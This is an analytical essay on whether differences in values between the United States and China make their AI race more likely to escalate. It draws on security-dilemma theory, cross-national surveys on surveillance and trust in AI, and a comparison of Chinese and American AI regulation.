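# Value Differences Between the United States and China and the Risk of Escalation in an AI Race

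## The AI race between the United States and China, and the claim about values

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in both countries see it as a source of military and economic power. Their competition to build or deploy the most advanced systems first is called the AI race, and each side fears the consequences of coming second. Many politicians and analysts also describe it as a contest of values between democracy and one-party rule, and they often add that this difference in values makes the competition more dangerous. This causal claim could be false even if the two countries' values do differ.

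American companies have the strongest models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with a score of 368. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

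Other measures give different gaps. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the top closed ones. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Percentages and months are hard to compare. Kimi's score is about 8 percent below Fable's, which sounds small but equals three months of progress at the frontier. The American lead is much larger in hardware. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about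 10 percent to China.

A lead of a few months is short enough that the country holding it may fear losing it. However, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks.

### The claim as a chain

Spelled out, the claim about values has five steps.

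1. The two countries hold different things to be right about AI: what a chatbot may say about politics, for instance, or how closely the police may watch a street with cameras.
2. Each government writes its own view into rules for AI companies.
3. The rules get in each other's way once products, chips and data cross borders, and the governments quarrel over them.
4. Each government comes to dread a world run on the other's values, and accepts more risk to avoid coming second. It may cut testing short, or put AI into weapons before anyone understands the system well.
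5. The conflict escalates, which means that it grows in intensity or scope, from trade measures through sabotage and cyberattack to armed force.

An AI race increases inequality as a side effect, because it draws chips, money and the power to set rules towards two countries and a few companies within them. Those who lose out may resent this, and the United States and China may compete for their support, which would give the two governments another source of dispute.

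Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. Two countries can regulate AI differently for decades without quarreling over it. A government can also take reckless risks because it fears a rival's army, even if it doesn't care about the rival's morals. This is a serious alternative to the whole explanation, because if fear of the rival's power is enough to produce the risk-taking and the escalation, the first three steps may be true and still explain very little.

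### What "values" can mean

In arguments about the AI race, "values" can mean what the public believes, what the law requires, or what leaders say. These can differ, so evidence about one is not enough to establish the others.

Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has directed AI companies to align their systems with the core socialist values, the Chinese Communist Party's official list. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested ten language models from each country with two established surveys, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey. The Chinese models tended to reinforce American values, possibly because their makers train them largely on English text and with methods that Americans designed. The surveys cover general moral attitudes, so a model could answer them like an American and still refuse to discuss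 the Party's leaders. Even so, the legal duty to uphold the core socialist values had not produced models that held those values in all areas.

Leaders' statements are another kind of evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of United States Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives linked the unfettered development of AI to the protection of American values, and that a number of senators then did the same. The companies had an obvious interest in making this link. Often leaders talk only about winning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican senator, Ted Cruz, saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, saying much the same. Neither senator mentions values in these remarks. The paper also cautions that policy deliberations in Beijing are opaque, so scholars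 have to infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of the rules. Chinese leaders' public statements are therefore weaker evidence of what they believe than an open hearing would be.

The steps in the argument from value differences to escalation depend on different senses of "values". Friction between regulators comes from what the law requires. Risk-taking and escalation depend on what a small number of leaders believe about the other side, and public opinion matters only to the extent that it influences those leaders. Each step needs to be tested under each sense of the word. A survey that finds American and Chinese citizens hold very different values is weak evidence about whether either government would order an attack.

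### Order at home, no authority abroad

One version of the claim is that the United States and China may escalate against each other even while each keeps disputes at home under control. An American company that objects to an AI law can sue, and voters can remove the politicians who passed it. In China, courts, police and censors settle or suppress disputes, and people have much less room to object. Either system can contain disputes without being fair. But no court or police force has authority over both states, so a dispute between them can keep growing.

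In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that because of that absence, even states content with the world as it is may fail to reach goals they share, since cooperating can end in disaster if the other side does not. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy threatened every other state with a coast or colonies. AI may make the problem harder. As Rendall and colleagues note, it is difficult to count the way planes or missiles are counted, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

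Jervis explained the difficulty with a game, the Stag Hunt. Hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each player ranks the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: everyone cooperates, the player defects while the others cooperate, everyone defects, and the player cooperates while another defects. Cooperation can fail even though it is everyone's first choice, because each hunter must be confident enough that the others will stay.

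How confident depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Take two players and give the four outcomes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, purely for illustration. If *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates, then cooperating is the better choice when

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

that is, when *p* is above one half. Now let the worst outcome, being the only one who cooperated, be worth −5 instead of 1. The required probability rises to seven eighths. Nobody in the example has become more aggressive. Trusting wrongly has become more expensive, and a player who was 70 percent sure of the other now defects.

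A state that wrongly trusts another can, at worst, lose its sovereignty. Jervis observed that this loss is less severe when the two states have compatible ideologies or a common culture, and he gave this as one reason why extreme differences in values and ideologies make international conflict worse. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, another of his examples, the two sides disagreed about how much harm misplaced trust would do. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

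Jervis's account of the security dilemma is probably the best theoretical support for the claim about values, but that support is limited. The dilemma arises because there is no authority above states, so it also exists between states with similar values. In his account, a difference in values raises the stakes of the existing dilemma.

### From trade measures to war

The steps below show what escalation would look like in an AI race, from mildest to worst, though a crisis could skip several of them.

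| Rung | AI example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade measures | American controls on exports of advanced chips to China | In force |
| Evasion and crackdown | Smuggling of controlled chips through third countries | Under way |
| Sabotage and cyberattack | An intrusion meant to cripple a rival's AI programme | Analysts' scenario |
| Armed attack on AI facilities | A strike on data centres | Analysts' scenario |
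| Regional war | A crisis over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips | Existing dispute; the war is a scenario |
| Nuclear war | A state risks a nuclear exchange to stop a rival's AI from giving it lasting dominance | Analysts' scenario |

There is much less evidence for the steps towards the bottom of the table. For smuggling, trade data suggest that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The more violent steps are mainly assessed by analogy, and Rendall and colleagues, who discuss all of them, say they are unsure. They doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the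 Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a government might do so again if it expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others.

History gives some reason to worry. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that arms races within an existing rivalry are associated with a markedly higher probability of war, and that the AI competition is part of such a rivalry. This is a correlation, however, and states that already expect to fight have good reason to arm. The Cold War is the obvious precedent for a conflict centred on values. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats it as primarily an ideological confrontation that made proxy wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense, although the causes of those wars were often local. The two superpowers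 never fought each other directly, so if the precedent holds, the people most at risk from a clash of values may live outside both the United States and China.

### Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry*

In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Bill Drexel clearly states the worry that moral differences will do damage of their own. He argues that analysts of the race focus on its military and economic side and miss the moral questions that the two countries will answer for everyone else. He picks out four domains and rates how much influence the two countries have in each and how likely they are to cooperate.

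| Domain | Examples | Influence of the two countries | Potential for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict norms | Autonomous weapons, human judgement in war | Medium | Low |
| State power | Surveillance, censorship, predictive policing | High | Negligible |
| Emerging bioethics | Genetic engineering, reproductive selection | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | AI in high-risk fields such as biosecurity, loss of control over AI agents | Medium | Medium-low |

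Drexel connects values to danger most directly when he discusses bioethics. He sees "fundamental differences in moral visions" between the countries, and says that powerful genetic techniques lend themselves to "a race to the bottom in ethical standards" if the two governments do not coordinate. Presumably, the country with fewer scruples moves first and the other relaxes its own limits to keep up. He also expects a wider race to the bottom in norms, but one triggered by near-equal capability combined with a China that will not cooperate. A difference in values may help to explain the refusal, but the balance of power is also a major cause of this wider race.

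The report also gives an example of how inequality could in turn affect the rivalry. Some developing countries suspect that strict safety rules are meant to keep them from using AI fully, and according to Drexel, Beijing has encouraged this suspicion to America's disadvantage.

Drexel wants the United States to extend its lead as far as it can, because he thinks cooperation is unlikely and the race has already begun. The security dilemma is a strong objection to this. Jervis warned that a state which makes itself safe by becoming much more powerful than others gives them reason to arm, because it could also use that power to exploit them. Rendall and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite of Drexel's policy. They want the United States to put safety first, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. Drexel's own historical account also gives reason not to be too pessimistic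 about cooperation, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked together in space despite fierce ideological divisions.

Much also depends on how deep the moral differences are. In bioethics, Drexel infers these differences from China's record in genetic research and reproductive control, including the one-child policy. That record is evidence of what the government has done, but it doesn't establish what Chinese citizens think is right.

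## How far apart American and Chinese values on AI are

*Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (Shen and Kessler, 2024), from the centre-left Washington think tank Third Way, draws a sharper contrast than Drexel does and extends it to ordinary people. Shen and Kessler list six pairs of opposed values that they expect to determine the competition's outcome.

| United States | China | Main evidence offered |
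|---|---|---|
| Free market | Market authoritarianism | Growth and inequality; Xi Jinping's "common prosperity" campaign |
| Rule of law, checks and balances | Rule of state, top-down authority | A regulatory crackdown that wiped $1.1 trillion off China's big technology companies |
| Privacy, equal treatment | Collectivism, deference to authority | Opinion polls; China's treatment of the Uyghur minority |
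| Free speech, free press | Social harmony, stability | The First Amendment; Chinese censorship |
| Pluralism | Homogeneity | Immigrants make up almost one in seven US residents, and one in 1,000 in China |
| Beacon of democracy | Middle Kingdom | Each country's foreign policy and its view of its own history |

Most of this evidence, like Drexel's, contains little about what Chinese citizens think. Privacy is the only topic on which Shen and Kessler rely much on public polls. They report that 91 percent of Chinese people trusted their government in 2022, compared with 37 percent of Americans. In a survey of Chinese consumers, only 19 percent were unwilling to give personal information in return for good, personalized services. In another, 39 percent wanted to keep the same number of surveillance cameras in their community and 38 percent wanted more. Shen and Kessler trace these attitudes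 partly to centuries of Confucian ethics. They write that Americans "will never accept" data collection on the Chinese model, and cite a 2015 survey in which over 90 percent said it was important to control who had access to their data.

Apart from the trust figures, these poll results come from different questions in the two countries. A person can value control over their data and still hand it over for a better service, as many American smartphone users do.

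### Two questions about surveillance

The World Values Survey, an academic programme, asks people around the world the same questions. For its seventh round, it surveyed 2,596 Americans in 2017 (World Values Survey, 2024) and 3,036 people in China in 2018 (World Values Survey, 2023). One question asked whether the government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas.

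| Answer (percent) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely should | 21.9 | 43.0 |
| Probably should | 44.4 | 39.1 |
| Probably should not | 22.1 | 10.6 |
| Definitely should not | 10.6 | 7.0 |

Majorities in both countries accepted street cameras, even though these are a standard example of how the two countries' values differ. About 66 percent of American respondents and 82 percent of Chinese respondents thought the government should have the right to use them, and the Chinese respondents were much more emphatic. These figures have not been adjusted to match each population, so the true ones may differ by a few points. The question also didn't specify what happens to the footage, so an American may have pictured a camera above a car park, while a Chinese respondent may have pictured a network that recognizes faces.

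Majorities in the two countries disagree about whether the government should monitor private communications. In the Chinese data from the World Values Survey (2023), 61 percent said the government should have the right to monitor e-mails and other information exchanged online. According to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans think the government could be monitoring their phone calls* (2017), 57 percent of Americans in a 2015 survey called it unacceptable for their government to monitor American citizens' communications. The surveys differ in wording and year, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Around half of the Americans found it acceptable to monitor citizens of other countries, which suggests that some Americans' objection depends on who is being monitored.

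### Computing a cultural distance

Researchers can turn answers like these into a single number. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond WEIRD Psychology*, adapted a measure from population genetics, where it shows how much of the genetic variation lies between populations and how much lies inside them. For a yes-or-no question, let *D* be the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. If a share *p* of the people say yes, then *D* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). The distance between two countries is

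(*D* for both countries pooled − average *D* inside each country) ÷ *D* for both countries pooled.

A distance of 0 means that people in both countries answer a question in the same proportions, and a distance of 1 means that everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no. A full index averages the distance over many questions.

On the item about public cameras, 66 percent of respondents in the United States and 82 percent in China answered "should." If every other answer counts as a no, *D* is 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.449 for the United States and 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.295 for China, an average of 0.372. If each country makes up half of the pool, 74 percent of the pool says yes, and the pool's *D* is 0.385. The distance is the difference between the pool's *D* and the average, 0.013, divided by 0.385, or about 0.03. Only around 3 percent of the variation in answers is between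 the two countries, and the rest is among people in the same country.

The index has a serious weakness as a predictor of friction because it does not measure whether the majorities in the two countries agree, which matters in politics. The two majorities agree about cameras but disagree about monitoring messages. Yet if the 43 percent of Americans who did not call monitoring messages unacceptable all accepted it, the distance on that question would also be about 0.03. The index also gives every question the same weight, whether or not governments would quarrel over it.

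### Authority, trust and freedom

The gaps are often larger on broader values. *China as Number One?* (Zhong and Inglehart, 2024) uses the World Values Survey to compare China with the English-speaking countries as a group, including the United States.

| Percent who | China | English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|
| Say most people can be trusted | 64 | 43 |
| Hold "materialist" values, putting economic and physical security first | 50 | 20 |
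| Say men make better political leaders than women | 50 | 17 |
| Have signed a petition or might sign one | 49 | 93 |

In the same book, the political scientist Wenfang Tang measures support for a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. China scored 53 in 2018, up from 37 in 2000, and the United States scored 32 in the survey's sixth round, in the early 2010s. Tang presents these scores as percentages, but they are probably averages on a scale from 0 to 100, as his figures for surveillance are. Under either reading, the Chinese public was clearly more willing to accept such a leader.

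However, Tang also found that Chinese respondents rated free elections and individual freedom as highly important to democracy. In the sixth round, people in both countries were equally satisfied with their own democracy, at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many Americans would find it absurd that Chinese citizens call their system democratic. Tang's explanation is that elections and freedom mean different things in China. If so, respondents in the two countries can give similar answers about the same word while holding different values.

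Zhong and Inglehart explain the gaps differently from Third Way. In their theory, people who grow up poor or unsafe put security first, and those who grow up prosperous and safe care more about self-expression and tolerance. China became prosperous only recently, so its values should shift as younger generations replace older ones. Confucian heritage also matters in their theory, but it can't explain China's political system. Japan and Taiwan share much of that heritage, and in a 2018 ranking of 159 countries by political freedom they came 12th and 22nd, ahead of the United States at 33rd and China at 145th.

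The shift in values has been uneven, though. The share of Chinese respondents who said homosexuality was never acceptable fell from 90 percent in 1990 to 48 percent in 2013, then rose to 67 percent in 2018. John James Kennedy, who wrote the chapter on social values, suspects Xi's emphasis on traditional culture contributed to the reversal. A government may therefore be able to widen a gap in values within a few years.

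### The Moral Machine

The best-known study of moral differences over AI is now mostly of historical interest. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) asked visitors to a website which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The scenarios varied nine things: the characters' number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. The researchers used almost 40 million decisions to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people would spare a character.

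They then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers. The United States fell into a Western cluster with much of Europe, and China into an Eastern one with Japan and several mainly Muslim countries, such as Indonesia and Pakistan. A third cluster, the Southern one, contained much of Latin America. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the old, but people in all three clusters tended to spare humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones. Countries culturally more distant from the United States also tended to give answers about the car that differed more from American ones, which suggests that the experiment measured real cultural differences.

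The sample was poorly suited to comparing nations. Participants chose to visit the site, and most were young, college-educated men. Such people may resemble one another across borders more than their fellow citizens do, in which case the experiment understates the difference between China and the United States. Participants also had to choose whom the car would spare. When Bigman and Gray (2020) let people answer that a car should treat everyone equally, many did, so some of the preferences over age or status may result from the lack of that option. The two governments also seem unlikely to quarrel over whom a car should spare.

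### What each public expects from AI

American and Chinese answers differ most on survey questions about AI itself. The public relations firm Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025 for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025).

| Answer (percent) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 87 | 32 |
| "Embrace" its growing use | 54 | 17 |
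| "Reject" its growing use | 10 | 49 |
| Expect people like them to be left behind by generative AI | 26 | 54 |
| Expect it to improve most people's work lives | 71 | 40 |
| Expect it to lift people out of poverty | 73 | 33 |
| Expect business leaders not to be honest about job cuts | 39 | 70 |

By the formula above, the distance between the two countries on trust in AI is 0.31, about ten times the distance on public cameras.

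Some of the labels overstate the answers they summarize. The poll asked people whether they felt resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic or passionate about the growing use of AI. Edelman counted the first two answers as rejection, so the 49 percent of Americans who "reject" AI include people who were only hesitant. For the last four rows, respondents had to pick either an optimistic or a pessimistic statement, with no middle option for someone who expected, for example, that AI would help some workers and hurt others.

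Other surveys found similar differences. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), draws on an Ipsos poll from spring 2025. China and Indonesia had the highest shares of people who said AI products excited them, and in both countries fewer than half said such products made them nervous. People in North America and Europe were generally less excited and more nervous. 67 percent of Americans expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while people in China were among the most positive about its effect on the job market. In a 2024 Pew survey, 64 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 5 percent expected more.

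Support for regulation is much harder to compare, because these surveys lack Chinese answers on it. In the United States, according to Stanford HAI, 41 percent said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 27 percent said it would go too far. Ipsos found that 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in a comparison that did not include China. The result depends heavily on wording, since 44 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center in the same year that they trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, but not China. Edelman did survey people in China, but did not ask them whether they trusted government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about AI.

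Edelman asked people in both countries what would make them more enthusiastic about generative AI. Government programmes to support its use appealed to 73 percent in China and 49 percent in the United States. Seeing more evidence that AI benefits their own country appealed to almost identical shares, at 66 and 64 percent.

None of this is strong evidence of a moral disagreement. Whether AI will lift people out of poverty is a prediction, and two people who both want that outcome can disagree about how likely it is. Trust in AI may also follow from trust in the institutions that supply it. Edelman's (2026) average of trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organizations is 80 percent in China and 47 percent in the United States. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell worldwide going into 2026 but rose in China.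 General trust probably explains a good part of the gap over AI, but not all of it, because the AI gap is larger. People in China are also not optimistic about everything. The share who believed the next generation would be better off fell 13 points in a year, according to Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2026).

### Whether the Chinese answers are reliable

A Chinese respondent may fear that a critical answer will reach the authorities. In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted the national government. Hickel's *Support for government in China* quotes this figure and discusses whether such results are accurate.

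Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used list experiments to test whether direct survey questions overstate support for the Chinese Communist Party. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Each person says only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of any single statement. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. When asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents supported the party. In the list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 percent.

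That is a large drop, though it still leaves a majority. A question about trust in AI is less dangerous to answer than a question about the Party, so fear probably inflates the AI figures less. Questions about what the government has a right to monitor are more susceptible to this bias, and the true share of Chinese who think it has a right to read e-mails could be below 61 percent, or even below half.

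Censorship can also affect people's honest answers. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing a way around China's internet controls and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged them to read it, they kept reading afterwards, and their knowledge, beliefs and attitudes changed substantially. Some of the difference between the two publics may therefore come from what the Chinese government lets people read. Consistent with this, Tang found that respondents who relied more on official media were more supportive of surveillance, although people who already favored the government may simply prefer its media.

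Online polls tend to reach younger, richer and more urban people. Edelman puts internet access at 92 percent in China and 93 percent in the United States, so access is not the main cause, but the people who join survey panels may still be unusual. By contrast, only 40 percent of the people the World Values Survey interviewed in China lived in cities. A 47-country online survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which Stanford HAI also reports, found differences between countries that held up after the researchers controlled for age and education. Oversampling city dwellers probably inflates the measured Chinese enthusiasm for AI, but it is unlikely to account for a gap of 55 points.

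A bigger reason for caution about exact numbers is that they can vary between polls. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) put trust in AI at 72 percent in China, 15 points below the October poll. The American figure was 32 percent in both.

### Differences inside each country

Trust in AI differs much more between the two countries than within them. In Edelman's October poll, 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 trusted AI, compared with 23 percent of those over 55. In China, the figures were 88 and 86 percent. Income makes more difference than age, but even among the richest quarter of Americans, 47 percent expected to be left behind, compared with 36 percent of the poorest quarter of Chinese.

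Chinese people's political views vary more than Third Way's list implies. Tang found that more educated and higher-class respondents were less supportive of government surveillance. *Developments in China's Public Opinion from Hu to Xi* (2023) found that trust in the government had grown, but that its legitimacy was less secure among young people and those of the lowest social status.

The American public and American AI experts also disagree sharply. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 73 percent of the experts, meaning people who had written for or presented at AI conferences, thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. That 50-point gap is much larger than the 31-point gap between the American and Chinese publics on Edelman's question about work lives, though the comparison is rough because the two questions were worded differently.

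## How each country writes its values into AI rules

A company has to follow its government's rules whether or not the public shares the values behind them. China's rules about values apply to every chatbot open to the public. The US federal government sets such rules mainly for the AI it buys, and their content has changed from one president to the next.

### China's measures on generative AI

China has no single AI law. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, regulators issue separate rules for each new technology, on top of general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft.

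China's main rules for chatbots are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They cover AI that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and universities that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. Article 4 begins with a duty to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The twelve official values are prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. Most American politicians would endorse nearly all of these words. The bans that follow give Article 4 its practical force. They cover content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful.

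Many of the other duties are similar to those in Western laws. Providers must work to prevent discrimination by race, sex, age or belief, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for the personal information they train on. But Article 9 also makes the provider responsible for what its AI generates, as the producer of that content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. It must also act against customers who use the service for illegal activities, and keep the records.

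The first draft, from April 2023, was stricter. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, it would have required a government safety review for every model and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final version requires a review only for services offered to the public, and calls for companies to take effective measures where the draft had demanded results. The government evidently wanted a successful AI industry as well as chatbots that followed its rules, and Article 3 gives development and security equal weight.

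The wording is still vague. Article 5, for example, encourages content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting". Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, argues that foreign regulators can't know what such words permit, though Chinese readers may. She also thinks Western democracies are unlikely to build on a framework that starts from the legitimacy of Party rule, even though China's 2021 ethical norms for AI name widely shared principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability.

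### What a chatbot must pass before release

A service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, contains the tests. Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

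| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
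| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless medical information | 20 |

A company that follows the standard takes these steps:

1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
2. It filters the remaining data. An assessor then checks at least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean.
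3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must contain none of them.
4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass just by avoiding politics.
5. It files the assessment and other documents with the regulator.

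The duties continue after release. The company has to employ people to monitor the service, check what users type, and suspend those who keep entering banned material. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords for its assessments and updates the list weekly.

The first group in the table defines "core socialist values" much more narrowly than the official list does. A model violates them if it produces any of eight kinds of forbidden content, and nothing in the group tests whether the model favors equality or friendliness. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found that Chinese models give American answers to surveys of general moral attitudes, and the narrow definition helps explain how they could do so and still pass such tests.

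The standard is probably looser in practice than on paper. It is a recommended standard, which Legal 500 describes as not legally enforceable, although regulators often refer to such standards when judging whether a company has complied with the law. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A model can also meet the standard even if one in ten of its sampled answers contains banned content.

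### Labels, companions and enforcement

Since September 2025, Chinese rules have also required two kinds of label on AI-generated content, one visible to users and one in the file's metadata, where platforms must look for it. The stated aim is to stop people from mistaking synthetic content for real. The metadata label also makes content easier to trace, which could help the police catch fraudsters and find dissidents.

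In 2026 the government added rules on ethics and on AI companions. Since March, according to Legal 500, organizations whose AI work raises ethical risks have needed an internal ethics committee to review it. Some high-risk projects, such as models that strongly affect public opinion, may also need a review by outside experts.

China's rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July and apply to AI that imitates a human personality and offers continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, foster emotional dependence, or use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions, and they must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user appears suicidal. The article of the rules that protects users from manipulation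 also bans violations of core socialist values and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

Enforcement became stricter too. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, including services that had skipped filing. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agency penalized the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. In September the agency published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models. Some of the new work has little to do with ideology. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that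 Chinese authorities are building a test for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

### The United States from Biden's order to Trump's

American federal policy has been less stable. Yang compares President Obama's 2016 AI report, which used the phrase "national security" five times in 58 pages, with President Trump's 2019 order, which from the start presented American leadership in AI as vital to economic and national security.

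President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest the federal government has come to general rules for advanced AI. It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also told agencies to prepare guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about people. The order did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and it did not restrict what a chatbot could say about politics.

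Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". His AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It proposed cutting regulation and removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the government's voluntary guide to AI risk. It kept federal testing of advanced models for national security risks.

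Emmie Hine, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, sees more continuity between the Trump and Biden administrations than people often assume, because Biden also built his policy around countering China, partly through export controls. She describes "American values" in Trump's first-term rhetoric as an ill-defined phrase, used more to attack China than to set policy. Chinese documents, by contrast, rarely mention a race and often speak of ethical pluralism and international cooperation. Hine attributes this to both sincere belief and diplomatic strategy.

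Trump gave one value legal form in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order he signed the day he released the Action Plan. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means its developers have not deliberately built partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of a forbidden ideology is DEI, so it takes a side in an American political dispute while requiring neutrality.

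Both the Chinese and American governments name ideas that they don't want AI to promote, but the American order is much narrower because it covers only federal purchases. A company that breaks its terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system, but it can still sell the same model to everyone else. However, making one model for all customers may be cheaper, in which case the government's preferences would also reach the public.

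### States against the federal government

Much of the binding American law on AI comes from the states. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, so part of the old federal policy survives in state law. Another California law requires providers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. China's rules require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. California has also passed a law on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated images, video and audio.

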